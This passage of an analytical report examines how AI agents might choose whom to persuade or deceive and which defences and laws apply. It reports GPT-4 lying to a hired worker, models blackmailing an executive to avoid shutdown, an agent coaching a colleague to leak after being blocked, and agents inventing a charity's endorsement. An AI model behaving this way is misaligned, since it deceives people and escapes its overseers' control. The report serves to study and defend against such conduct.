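GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, reasoning that it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse. The published instructions did not include this. The plan failed because the last CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 sent the worker's answer.

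ARC Evals doesn't explain why GPT-4 picked this worker. The model had no information about whom he trusted and didn't need any, because he was working for money and a good review. Most other workers on the list would probably have done the job too. The test therefore shows that a model could deceive someone it had hired, but it provides almost no evidence about how a model would choose its targets.

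According to the GPT-4 system card, outside experts tested whether the model was useful for social engineering, including identifying targets. It struggled to list targets but wrote realistic messages when given background on one. ARC Evals also tested phishing against a particular person, so GPT-4 did not have to choose the target. Overall, the team found GPT-4 ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself, though it tested earlier versions than the one OpenAI released.

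### Blackmail in a fictional mailbox

In 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments in which a model managed email for an invented company. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many of the models tested threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

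Anthropic tested 16 models, and some models from every developer behaved harmfully in at least some cases, according to a passage Willison quotes. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest blackmail rate, at 96%. GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1 had rates close to 80%.

These experiments provide little evidence about how a model would choose whom to write to. The person who could stop the shutdown was also the person with the secret, so the model only had to notice that both facts concerned the same man. Blackmail also works through fear and doesn't require the target to trust anyone. In one published example, however, Opus 4 used a relationship it had found in the mailbox when it sent the executive's wife a message disguised as an automated company alert.

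The usual objection is that the scenario was contrived. Its designers put a useful secret in a small mailbox and left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown. A real mailbox contains thousands of routine messages, and an agent could usually argue its case instead. The rates therefore don't measure how often agents would blackmail people at work, but they do show that models would use private information against someone when the opportunity was obvious.

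In Anthropic's data, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The gap suggests that recognising a test made this model behave better. This is evidence against the idea, which critics also suspected, that the models recognised a story and played their part in it.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this scenario. But Anthropic also found that training a model on situations very similar to the test could lower its blackmail rate without improving its behaviour on a broader assessment. Models may also blackmail less because they recognise the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal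 representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

### An agent that compared its colleagues

Lynch and colleagues also describe the closest published case to an agent choosing a person. In a simulated workplace, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models with a perfect score on blackmail, played Atlas, an assistant to a safety team at Anthropic. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety claim and reported this to the company's leaders, who told Atlas to drop the matter. After the product launched, Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

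Atlas then considered which colleagues might act in its place. Misha had resigned, and Carlos had the documents but had said he couldn't act. Jenny, a junior researcher, was frightened but possibly willing. Atlas gave Jenny evidence and helped her word a question, which she posted in a channel shared with other companies.

Atlas was selecting a target, since it compared several people by what they could do and how willing they seemed. The published excerpts don't show it considering whom Jenny trusted. It may not have needed to, because she had good reason to trust Atlas itself, which had earlier in the simulation helped her report a concern that turned out to be a real software bug.

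Another AI model played all the colleagues from a detailed script. The script barred them from suggesting a leak but left the outside channel easy to see. Jenny also contacted Atlas several times on her own, and Atlas told her it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. Atlas's concern about the safety claim was legitimate, so the case doesn't show that the model would recruit someone for a fraud.

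Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to count this kind of coaching. They counted only runs in which a model itself sent confidential information outside the company, which happened in 9 of 260 runs across 13 models and in none of Opus 4.5's 20 runs. Tests that count only an agent's direct actions can miss cases where the agent gets a person to act instead.

### Agents that emailed real people

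AI Village is a public experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals in the real world. The non-profit organisation Sage started it in April 2025 and gives each agent a computer, internet access and an email account. By the end of that year, 19 models had worked on 16 goals, according to Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

On 22 December 2025, the organisers told the agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could, for a variety of people, and to get confirmation that each act was appreciated. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a summary written by a Claude model, lists Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li among the recipients. By Christmas Day, the agents had recorded 157 acts and one confirmed warm reply, from someone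 with a chair caning business.

Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, replied only "Stop." Rob Pike, a co-creator of the language Go, was furious and publicly posted the email he had received. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) traced that email to Claude Opus 4.5 and argued that contacting a stranger should remain a human decision. The next day, the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first.

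The agents seem to have chosen people largely for their fame. Training data contains a lot about famous programmers, which makes it easy to write them specific, flattering notes. But fame is a poor guide to who wants to hear from an agent, and famous people can complain to a large audience. The goal also rewarded sending many messages, so the agents had little reason to be selective.

Other agents have chosen recipients in similar ways, relying on reputation or topic without needing a relationship graph. Schneier, a well-known security expert, suggests in his September 2026 post *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* that training data marks him as someone to write to about security. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* describes an agent that wrote to a researcher because of the subject of their work.

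### An endorsement that never happened

In autumn 2025, AI Village agents promoted a tool for checking who qualifies for welfare benefits, and later a puzzle game. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, but only a few dozen reached anybody because the models had invented most of the addresses.

The charity Heifer International replied to decline the benefits tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the reply as evidence that the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that the reply was "social proof". Over dozens of emails, the claim grew until Claude Opus 4.1 told recipients that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world. Throughout this period, Opus 4.1's notes included a rejection it had received from Heifer.

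The agents used a trusted charity's name without its consent. They picked Heifer because it was the only charity that had replied, and there is no sign that they considered whether the recipients trusted it. An agent with a good relationship graph could have picked a more persuasive name for each recipient, but anyone could have exposed the lie just as easily by asking the charity.

The organisers found no stated intention to lie behind these emails. They later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning from across the project and found 64 (about 0.06%) in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. A monitor that looks only for such statements would therefore miss many false claims.

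In an earlier AI Village project, OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts and convinced the other agents that it was real, which wasted more than eight hours. Newer models were more reliable but raised less money. Tekofsky, in *More capable AI, less money raised*, reports that the 2026 agents raised $510 for charity, compared with about $2,000 a year earlier. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to the audience, which had supplied most of the first year's donations but was less engaged in 2026. People could no longer join the agents' chat, and AI fundraising had lost some of its novelty. An agent's success may depend more on whether people are already interested than on how capable the agent is.

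### Hiring instead of persuading

An agent with money can often hire someone instead of persuading them. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in 2026, lets agents hire people for jobs such as collecting parcels, taking photographs and attending meetings. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* explains that people list their location, skills and hourly rate, and agents search the listings, book someone and pay from a digital wallet. The company's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, describes live projects, including a laundromat managed by an AI.

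*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 jobs posted on the site. Software had posted 99 of them (32.7%) directly rather than through the ordinary website. This share is only a rough guide to how many jobs came from autonomous agents, because a person can write a simple script that posts jobs, and an agent can use the ordinary website. The study also found six kinds of abuse, including credential fraud and impersonation.

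An agent that hires through a marketplace chooses workers by price, location and skill. The worker doesn't have to trust the agent much if the site holds the payment until the job is done. The agent therefore doesn't need a relationship graph for many errands. Hiring is much less useful for getting Ines's approval, because offering money to her or another approver would be a bribe, which they might report.

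### What persuasion tests leave out

AI companies have tested persuasion mostly on targets that the researchers supply. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, for example, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another. OpenAI originally included persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's 2024 *GPT‑4o System Card* states that OpenAI may deploy only models rated "medium" or below once safeguards are in place. It rated GPT-4o's persuasion as medium, narrowly above low. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks and left it to other policies.

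By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in 2025. The threshold covers models that could cause severe harm by systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a paper by the company's researchers, measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether its conversations changed what people believed and did. A model that used more of these tactics wasn't reliably more effective.

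The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must assess for their most advanced models. Its description of this risk mentions personalised targeting, but is concerned with large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. Ines falls into neither group, though her approval could change how a whole company gets paid. The code gives companies considerable freedom to choose their tests.

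Government institutes have tested whether agents refuse to commit fraud. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which participants from eight countries and the European Commission gave two models 158 tasks with simulated tools, half on fraud and half on leaks of sensitive information. When a task was openly malicious, only an outright refusal counted as a pass. In some harmless tasks, several possible recipients had the same name, and the agent could pass by asking which one the user meant. These tasks are a useful test of whether an agent notices that it doesn't know whom to contact, but they don't test whether it picks the person who is easiest to persuade.

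| Test | What it measures | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 phishing task | Whether the model can carry out an attack on a particular person | Researchers |
| MakeMePay | Whether the model gets money from another model | Researchers |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation study | Manipulative tactics and their effects on participants | Researchers |
| Seah and colleagues | Refusal of harmful tasks and safe handling of harmless ones | The task, apart from unclear recipients |
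| *Agentic Misalignment* | Whether the model blackmails the executive | In effect, the scenario |
| Lynch and colleagues, safety-claim scenario | Whether the model itself leaks information | The model, but nobody scores its choice |

A model could therefore become much better at choosing targets without any of these scores changing. The UK incident involving open-source maintainers also began when an agent itself searched for someone to approach, a step that a test with an assigned target would have left out.

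### How to test target selection safely

Researchers could use a fictional company to test whom an agent chooses to persuade, without involving real people. The company would have 60 employees, 20 of whom could grant the approval the agent needs. A hidden table would record how much each employee trusts each colleague on each subject. The researchers would generate emails, chats and code reviews that fit the table. They could add some misleading evidence, such as two colleagues who write to each other constantly because they disagree. The agent would have no internet access, so it couldn't contact a real person by mistake.

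The agent would name one employee to ask and one colleague to mention in the request. The researchers would use the same wording every time, so that good writing couldn't make up for a bad choice. A fixed formula would calculate each employee's chance of complying from the hidden trust values. This is better than having a language model play the employees, because the model's answers might depend on details that have nothing to do with trust.

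To measure how well the agent finds links, the researchers would ask it to list who trusts whom on the given subject. They would compare the list with the hidden table and calculate recall and precision. A link listed in the wrong direction would count as an error.

For the choice itself, they could use this score:

choice score = (*c* − *r*) / (*b* − *r*)

Here *c* is the chosen employee's chance of complying, *r* is the average chance among everyone who could grant the request, and *b* is the highest chance among them. Each is averaged over many fictional companies. An agent that chooses at random scores 0 on average, and one that always chooses the person most likely to comply scores 1. If *r* is 16%, *b* is 40% and *c* is 28%, the score is 0.5.

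The agent should also have to beat a simple rule, such as asking whoever exchanges the most messages with the colleague it plans to mention. If the people chosen by that rule have an average chance of 26%, the agent has gained only two percentage points by reading the messages.

Giving the agent the true trust table in a second round would show where it goes wrong. If its score rose from 0.5 to 0.95, that would mean it is good at choosing people but bad at working out who trusts whom. Such an agent could become much more dangerous if somebody gave it better data.

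Refusals need to be scored separately from the agent's choice of person. Half the tasks could be legitimate, such as finding a reviewer who will read a change carefully, and the other half could require finding an approver who won't notice a serious fault. The researchers would count how often the agent refuses each kind of task or takes the problem to its manager. Suppose one model refuses 90% of the harmful tasks and has a choice score of 0.8 on the other 10%, while another never refuses and has a choice score of 0.08. If refusals counted as zero, both would average 0.08 on the harmful tasks, but the first model would be far more dangerous if someone removed its tendency to refuse.

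A high score would show that an agent can infer the trust that researchers wrote into the messages. Real relationships leave messier evidence, so the agent might still misread Ines. A low score would be reassuring only if the agent had tried to do well. Models often recognise simulations, and an agent that recognised the test might choose badly on purpose or refuse more often than it would in real use.

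### Could recruited helpers contribute to a catastrophe?

Some researchers worry that an AI could recruit people to help it take control from humans or cause mass deaths. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among the abilities that could let an AI gain power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI without a body could get people to act for it by paying or tricking them. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues make the more limited claim that agents able to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles could have wide-reaching consequences that are hard to predict.

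The argument assumes that an agent would have some reason to seek power. The GPT-4 system card states that gaining power is part of the best plan for most possible objectives, because an agent with more resources is harder to stop and can do more. The best objection is that this describes an ideal planner with an arbitrary goal. Developers train models on particular tasks, and a trained model may never look for the best plan or pursue anything beyond its task. But a model can do harm without a lasting ambition. The agent in the UK incident deceived people to complete an exercise.

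It also assumes that people would help. The evidence is fairly good, since people have solved CAPTCHAs for a model, installed an app that one recommended and taken jobs from software. But those were small favours or paid errands. Someone who would collect a parcel for $20 may refuse to enter a guarded building, and people with access to dangerous materials or critical systems are usually trained to be suspicious. Choosing whom to ask based on trust could matter most in these cases, because few people have such access.

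A large group of helpers would also have to avoid detection for long enough. Suppose 50 people help an agent and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If the agent chose people with a 0.5% chance of reporting it, this would fall to 22%. Somebody would still have to do the steps that look alarming, even though helpers who each see only one ordinary errand might not know there is anything to report. One report could then lead investigators to the other helpers.

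Finally, the help has to be enough to cause a catastrophe, which is currently the weakest part of the argument. Persuading Ines to approve a bad change could disrupt a company's payroll, but that is far from causing mass deaths or a loss of human control. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. An AI developer has an interest in reaching that conclusion, and models have improved since then. However, an agent capable of planning a catastrophe might be able to break directly into the systems it needs, and would then have less use for human helpers and for a graph of whom they trust.

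## Defences at each step

An agent that wants Ines to approve a bad change has to find her, work out that she trusts Halvard, choose her and win her approval. A company can interfere with any of these steps, though every defence has a downside. Most of the measurements concern the last step, after a message has reached somebody.

### Hiding who knows whom

Universities and public bodies usually can't take staff names, roles and email addresses off their websites, because outsiders need to contact them. Czybik and colleagues therefore recommend removing only unnecessary personal details. A payroll company has more freedom and could publish one address for the whole team, leaving Ines, Tomas and Ruth off its website, though customers would then find it harder to reach them.

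Czybik's experiment did not test this advice, but its results give some reason to doubt it, since tailored emails worked worst on the people with the longest public profiles. A page that lists Ines's colleagues could still help an agent choose whom to approach, even if it doesn't help the agent write a better email.

Websites can also limit scraping, the automated copying of their pages. Czybik and colleagues avoided sites like LinkedIn and Facebook partly because collecting data there would have cost more and carried a greater risk of detection, so such limits have some effect. But the researchers still found information on about half of the university's staff by reading only the first five search results for each email address.

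A link between two employees stays visible unless both hide their lists of connections, so one person hiding their list conceals very little. If each employee independently has a 50% chance of hiding their list, 75% of links stay visible. Even if that chance rises to 90%, 19% of links stay visible.

A site could instead show a link only when both people agree. Ruth could then hide all her links by herself, and if half the staff did the same, 75% of links would disappear. The lists would become less useful to people looking for old friends or job contacts.

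Inside the company, the simplest defence is to give agents less to read. An agent that schedules Ines's meetings needs her calendar but not five years of her email. Czybik and colleagues recommend least privilege, the principle of giving each account only the access it needs, to limit the damage from a hijacked account. It also limits what an agent can learn about Ines's colleagues from her mailbox. But the agent becomes less useful, because it can't look up what Ines promised a supplier in March.

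Records of past decisions probably deserve the most protection, because they come closest to showing who trusts whom. An agent needs to know that Ines is allowed to approve payroll changes, but not that she grants nearly all of Halvard's requests within minutes. Auditors may need that information, so the company could keep the records but block agents from reading them.

### Confirming who is asking

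Sender authentication lets a mail system check that a message came from a server authorised by the sender's domain. In one common method, SPF, the domain publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. In another, DKIM, the sending server signs the message cryptographically. These checks would probably have stopped many of the forged emails in the Indiana experiment.

Sender checks such as SPF and DKIM don't stop mail from a hijacked account, because the company's own server sends it. Ho and colleagues treated a passed SPF or DKIM check as evidence that a phishing email came from a hijacked account rather than an outside forger. The checks also don't stop an agent that opens an account under an invented name, because the mail does come from that account.

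Ines can catch both tricks by contacting Halvard another way, such as by calling a number she already has. Replying to the email is not enough, because whoever controls the account will read the reply, and some of the attackers in Ho's study wrote back to reassure people who had doubts. Halvard sent Ines 31 requests last quarter, so checking them all would take two or three calls a week. A help desk with hundreds of requests a day couldn't call about each one, but it could call before resetting an administrator's password.

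The call works only if Ines makes it, and the agent chose her because she seldom questions Halvard. Requiring a call for certain requests is therefore safer than advising people to call when something seems odd. Neither helps if the agent has persuaded the real Halvard, because he will sincerely confirm the request.

### A second approver

The company could also require two people to approve each payroll change. In the earlier example, a tailored request had a 45% chance with Ines, 25% with Tomas and 5% with Ruth. If they decide independently, the bad change gets through this often:

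| Rule | Chance that the change gets through |
|---|---|
| One approver, chosen by the agent | 45% |
| One approver, drawn at random | 25% |
| Two approvers, both chosen by the agent | 11% |
| Two approvers, the first chosen by the agent and the second drawn at random | 7% |
| Two approvers, both drawn at random | 5% |

Drawing a single approver at random nearly halves the risk, because the agent can no longer use what it knows about trust to choose Ines. The company has to keep to the first draw, though, or an agent could withdraw and resubmit its request until it got the approver it wanted.

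The 11% is too optimistic if the agent uses Halvard's name, because Ines and Tomas both trust him to some extent. Suppose the use of his name is convincing half the time. When it is, Ines approves 80% of the time and Tomas 45%. When it isn't, they approve 10% and 5% of the time. Their overall chances are still 45% and 25%, but the chance that both approve is now

0.5 × 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 18%

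The second approval cuts the risk by about 60%, not by three quarters as it seemed to. If Tomas only ever approved bad changes that Ines would also approve, the risk would rise to 25%.

The chance that both approve could rise further if Tomas sees Ines's decision first and takes it as a sign that the code is sound. If her approval raises his chance of approving to 60%, both approve 27% of the time, which is more often than Tomas would have approved alone. The company can prevent this by hiding each decision until both have answered.

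Ruth is the best second approver because she doesn't take Halvard's word for anything. With her and Ines, the change gets through about 2% of the time. But honest changes would have to wait while Ruth read every line, and even if pairs were chosen at random, she would be in two out of three. The company might reserve her for changes that affect where money goes. In the 2026 attack on an open-source maintainer, the maintainer rejected the code, and the person who found the malware was, like Ruth, an outsider with no reason to trust its supposed author.

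A company could use its own relationship graph to pick approvers who don't trust the same people. But an attacker who stole that graph would already have most of what they need to choose whom to persuade.

### Spotting a hijacked account

Software can look for unusual messages from employees' accounts. Ho and colleagues built a detector that uses five features of each email, and the weights below show how much the trained model relied on each feature.

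| Feature | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Global link reputation | How popular the least popular linked site is worldwide | 0.42 |
| Number of recipients | How many different people get the email | 0.34 |
| Familiarity of the recipients | How closely they match a group that some employee wrote to in the past month | 0.17 |
| Suspicious wording | Whether the email contains any of about 150 phrases common in phishing | 0.06 |
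| Local link reputation | On how many days in the past month employees sent links to the same site | 0.01 |

The third feature compares two groups of recipients, *A* and *B*, by dividing the number of people in both by the number in either:

similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If a message from Halvard's account goes to Ines, Tomas, Ruth and a supplier, and somebody wrote to just the first three last week, the similarity is 3/4. An unusual combination of recipients would score close to zero.

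Ho and colleagues trained the detector on emails from April to June 2018 and tested it on 87.4 million emails from the following four months. It found 96 of 110 known attacks (87.3%), including 49 that nobody had reported. The true detection rate is probably lower, because the researchers knew only of attacks that users had reported or their own methods had found. The detector raised a little over 300 false alarms, and 44 of the 92 organisations had none. Just under a quarter of its alerts were real attacks, a good result when attacks are so rare.

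Earlier detectors relied more on unusual patterns of communication and raised far more false alarms. Ho and colleagues give their error rates, which imply very different workloads for a company whose staff send 10,000 emails a day:

| What the detector examines | False alarm rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's place in the network of contacts | 20% to 40% | 2,000 to 4,000 a day |
| Each sender's timing, writing style and message details | 1% to 10% | 100 to 1,000 a day |
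| Logins and network traffic | 0.004% | About three a week |
| The five features above | 0.00036% | About one a month |

These rates come from different sets of emails, so the comparison is rough, but the first two methods would overwhelm a security team. The third did well but needs detailed network records, which many organisations don't keep. A method based on writing style may work less well now that language models can imitate the account's owner.

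The best detector in the table is poorly suited to catching the attack on Ines. An email from Halvard can go only to Ines, whom he often writes to, and can ask her to approve a change on the company's own system without including a suspicious link. Ho and colleagues also suggest monitoring behaviour inside an account, such as unusual mailbox searches. This could catch an attacker who is still choosing a target, but it would be less effective against an assistant whose job is to search the mailbox.

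Ordinary filters may catch even less. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, the university's commercial spam filter flagged one of 3,949 simulated phishing emails. The researchers note that the invented senders' names could have exposed the campaign once somebody noticed the pattern, but an agent that writes to only one person leaves no such pattern.

### Training people to notice

Many companies send staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), tested this in a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UCSD Health, a large hospital system in California. The employees got about one email a month for eight months. Those who clicked saw only an error page if they were in the control group, or a training page if they were in one of four other groups.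 The training pages were static or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just clicked.

The training groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Click rates varied far more with the content of the email, from 1% or 2% of recipients for some emails to about 30% for others. The researchers found no significant link between how recently people had taken the hospital's yearly security course and how often they clicked.

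Few people paid attention to the training pages. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who hadn't. They may have been more careful to begin with, but people who completed static training did not have lower odds, which suggests that the interactive material helped. Each additional completed static session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. This may be partly because only people who keep failing can complete several sessions.

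Earlier workplace trials were no more encouraging. According to the hospital study's review of them, Lain and colleagues found that training made people more likely to fail, and Caputo and colleagues found no significant effect. Laboratory studies have had much more positive results, perhaps because volunteers spend several minutes on the material.

Clicking on one phishing email may even make people more likely to click on the next. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those, the researchers estimate that a click, together with the training page that followed, raised the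 chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

The increase mostly disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails, and it was slightly larger when the page pointed out warning signs in the email. These results are weaker evidence about training than the hospital trial's. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking without being harmed.

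Training that encourages reporting could help more than training that discourages clicking, since one report can warn the whole company. Employees in Hydari's study reported 5.6% of the emails. If recipients decide independently, the chance that at least one of 100 recipients reports an email is 99.7%. That chance falls to 44% with ten recipients and 5.6% with one. Reporting therefore protects well against bulk phishing but poorly against an attacker who carefully chooses one person.

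### Letting software help people check

An AI tool could examine emails for people who lack the time. In *A Defensive Mirroring Framework for Explainable Detection of AI-Enabled Spear Phishing*, Stavrakas, Crichigno and Hikmet tested a tool that looks up an email's links and sender in public databases and identifies persuasion tactics, including the abuse of familiar names. Participants recruited through a directory of non-profit organisations classified emails as phishing or legitimate.

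| Help given | Participants | Phishing emails caught | Legitimate emails wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 50% | 50% | About 51% |
| Results of the lookups | 70 | 74% | 20% | About 77% |
| The AI's verdict and a short explanation | 67 | 99% | 3% | About 98% |

People without help did no better than chance. Those who got the AI's verdict did extremely well, but this mostly shows that the verdicts were accurate and that people followed them. The experiment can't show whether they would have noticed a wrong verdict.

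The test also used equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails. If one email in 1,000 were phishing, people with the same error rates would flag about 29 legitimate emails for every phishing email they caught, and they might stop trusting the tool. A message from Halvard's real account would pass most lookups, because his address and the company's website have good reputations. To catch it, a tool would have to detect that the request itself was unusual for him.

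### Controls on the agent

An agent's operator can require it to get a person's approval before contacting anyone outside the organisation. That person must be able to judge the choice of recipient as well as the text. A manager who sees only a polite, accurate request to Ines has no reason to stop it. The manager would need to know that the agent also considered Tomas and Ruth, and chose Ines because she rarely reads the code.

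Such approvals take time, and a manager who gets 50 of them a day may start approving everything, much as Ines does. Automatic replies shouldn't count as approval, since GPT-6 Astra often treated one as permission in the UK tests. Adding a line to the instructions takes much less work, and in the same tests a line saying that anything not listed was out of bounds prevented most of the model's unsanctioned actions.

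A log of outgoing messages can reveal a pattern of harmful ones, though it can't stop the first. It should record the recipient, the name the agent used and the evidence for any endorsement it mentioned. In AI Village, agents claimed that a charity had adopted their tool, although their own email contained the charity's refusal. Software could check claimed endorsements before a message is sent. If an agent writes that Halvard supports a change, the software could look for a message in which he approved that version. The log would also show who talks to whom, so the company would have to restrict access to it.

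Agents can also disclose that they are AI. This would have helped the maintainers whom Kai Gritun emailed without revealing that it was an AI. But disclosure would do little to protect Ines from an agent that identifies itself but chooses to ask her because she is the least careful reviewer, and criminals' agents will not disclose at all.

Finally, a developer can train a model to refuse. This only has to be done once per model, and it can protect anyone the model might target, including people whose employers have no defences of their own. The large differences between models in the UK tests suggest that training matters a great deal. But refusal depends on the model recognising that it would harm a real person and treating that as a reason to stop, and Mythos 5 often attacked even when it predicted real harm. Attackers can also retrain an open model so that it no longer refuses.

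### Assistants that meet an impostor

The target of a request may itself be an AI. If Ines lets an assistant handle routine approvals, an attacker only has to convince the assistant that Halvard is asking. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how assistants respond to people who falsely claim to know their user. In 320 simulated scenarios, half in Chinese and half in English, another AI model posed as someone the user trusted and tried to get money or sensitive information.

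In the Chinese scenarios, attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6 and 84.3% of the time against the small open model Qwen3-8B. In the English scenarios, which were not tested on GPT-6, success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. Workplace attacks had the lowest success rate in Chinese, at 31.7%, but succeeded 65.0% of the time in English. An assistant that resists impostors in one language may therefore be much less safe in another.

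The assistants rarely checked what they were told. In the Chinese scenarios, they verified an average of about 14.5% of the claims they should have checked, and the best model verified 31.6%. Attacks succeeded much more often in scenarios where the assistant had no way to check. He et al. conclude that being able to verify claims is the main defence. But the attackers also knew more about the user in those scenarios, so the assistant's inability to check may not explain the whole increase.

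In the hardest scenarios, an accomplice answered the assistant's call and confirmed the lie. Some assistants then went ahead with more confidence. Phoning Halvard has the same weakness if he has already been persuaded. In another common failure, the attacker first asked for a small payment, such as a 50-yuan registration fee, and then for larger sums. The assistant judged each request separately without considering the total.

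Adding safety instructions cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 in Chinese from 18.1% to 0.6%, though attacks still succeeded 45% of the time when the attacker also inserted commands aimed at the assistant. But in a separate test, GPT-5.4 refused 55% of honest requests from real contacts with the instructions, up from 45% without them. The instructions also made another model, GLM-5, safer, but it more often falsely claimed to have taken actions such as calling the police.

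Training achieved a better balance between stopping attacks and accepting honest requests. Practice against simulated attackers cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B in Chinese from 84.3% to 38.8%, and the model refused only 5% of honest requests. That success rate is still far too high for an assistant that can release payments on its own.

### What the law requires

Several laws already cover parts of this threat, but they bind different people.

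| Law | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Providers of AI systems and organisations that use them |
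| EU and UK versions of the GDPR | Collecting, inferring and using personal data | Mainly organisations that decide why and how to use the data |
| UK Fraud Act 2006 | Dishonest false statements meant to bring a gain or cause a loss | People and companies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland |
| US impersonation rule | Posing as a government body or a business | People and businesses under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

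The EU's disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) say that an agent must disclose that it is an AI and for whom it is acting. A label at the top of an email could be enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not. Providers must also ensure that an agent discloses that it is an AI when someone asks, which GPT-4 failed to do with the TaskRabbit worker. The guidelines are not binding, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

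The duty can apply to companies outside the EU. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A July 2026 law delayed other parts of the Act, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that the law left this duty in place. The duty also applies to open-source systems. Systems built solely for research are exempt, and so is testing before release, unless it takes place in real-world conditions.

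Another exception applies when it is obvious that the other party is an AI. The European Commission gives the example of an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. The payroll agent might not need to disclose that it is an AI when Ines opens its chat window. An email in Halvard's name is different, because she couldn't tell from it that an AI wrote it.

Disclosure doesn't make manipulation legal. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques has applied since 2 February 2025, the date FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives for the first prohibitions. But the ban's threshold of significant harm probably excludes many small workplace deceptions, and choosing Ines for an honest request because she is careless may not count as manipulation.

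Data protection law applies earlier, when somebody builds the graph. An estimated score of 0.9 for how much Ines trusts Halvard is almost certainly personal data about both of them, even if it comes from public pages. An organisation needs a legal basis for making such estimates and should collect no more data than necessary. But Ines may never learn that the estimate exists, which makes it hard for her to object.

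Fraud law applies to a criminal who tells an agent to impersonate Halvard. It is harder to apply when a manager asks only for the change to go live by Friday and the agent lies without being told to, because a prosecutor would have to show that a person was dishonest.

In the US, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) also covers posing as a business's officials or agents. According to Mondaq's *FTC's New Impersonation Rule Takes Effect Today*, the rule bans false claims of affiliation or sponsorship too, and the FTC can seek civil penalties. An agent could break the rule by posing as Halvard in his role at the company, but not by posing as Ines's husband, Emil.

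The FTC has proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of private individuals. It also asked whether the rule should cover firms, such as AI platforms, that supply tools they know or should know people are using for harmful impersonation. TINA.org's *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* records a January 2025 hearing on the proposal. Covering these firms would put some responsibility on companies that can see when their tools are used to impersonate many people, whereas Ines sees only the message sent to her.
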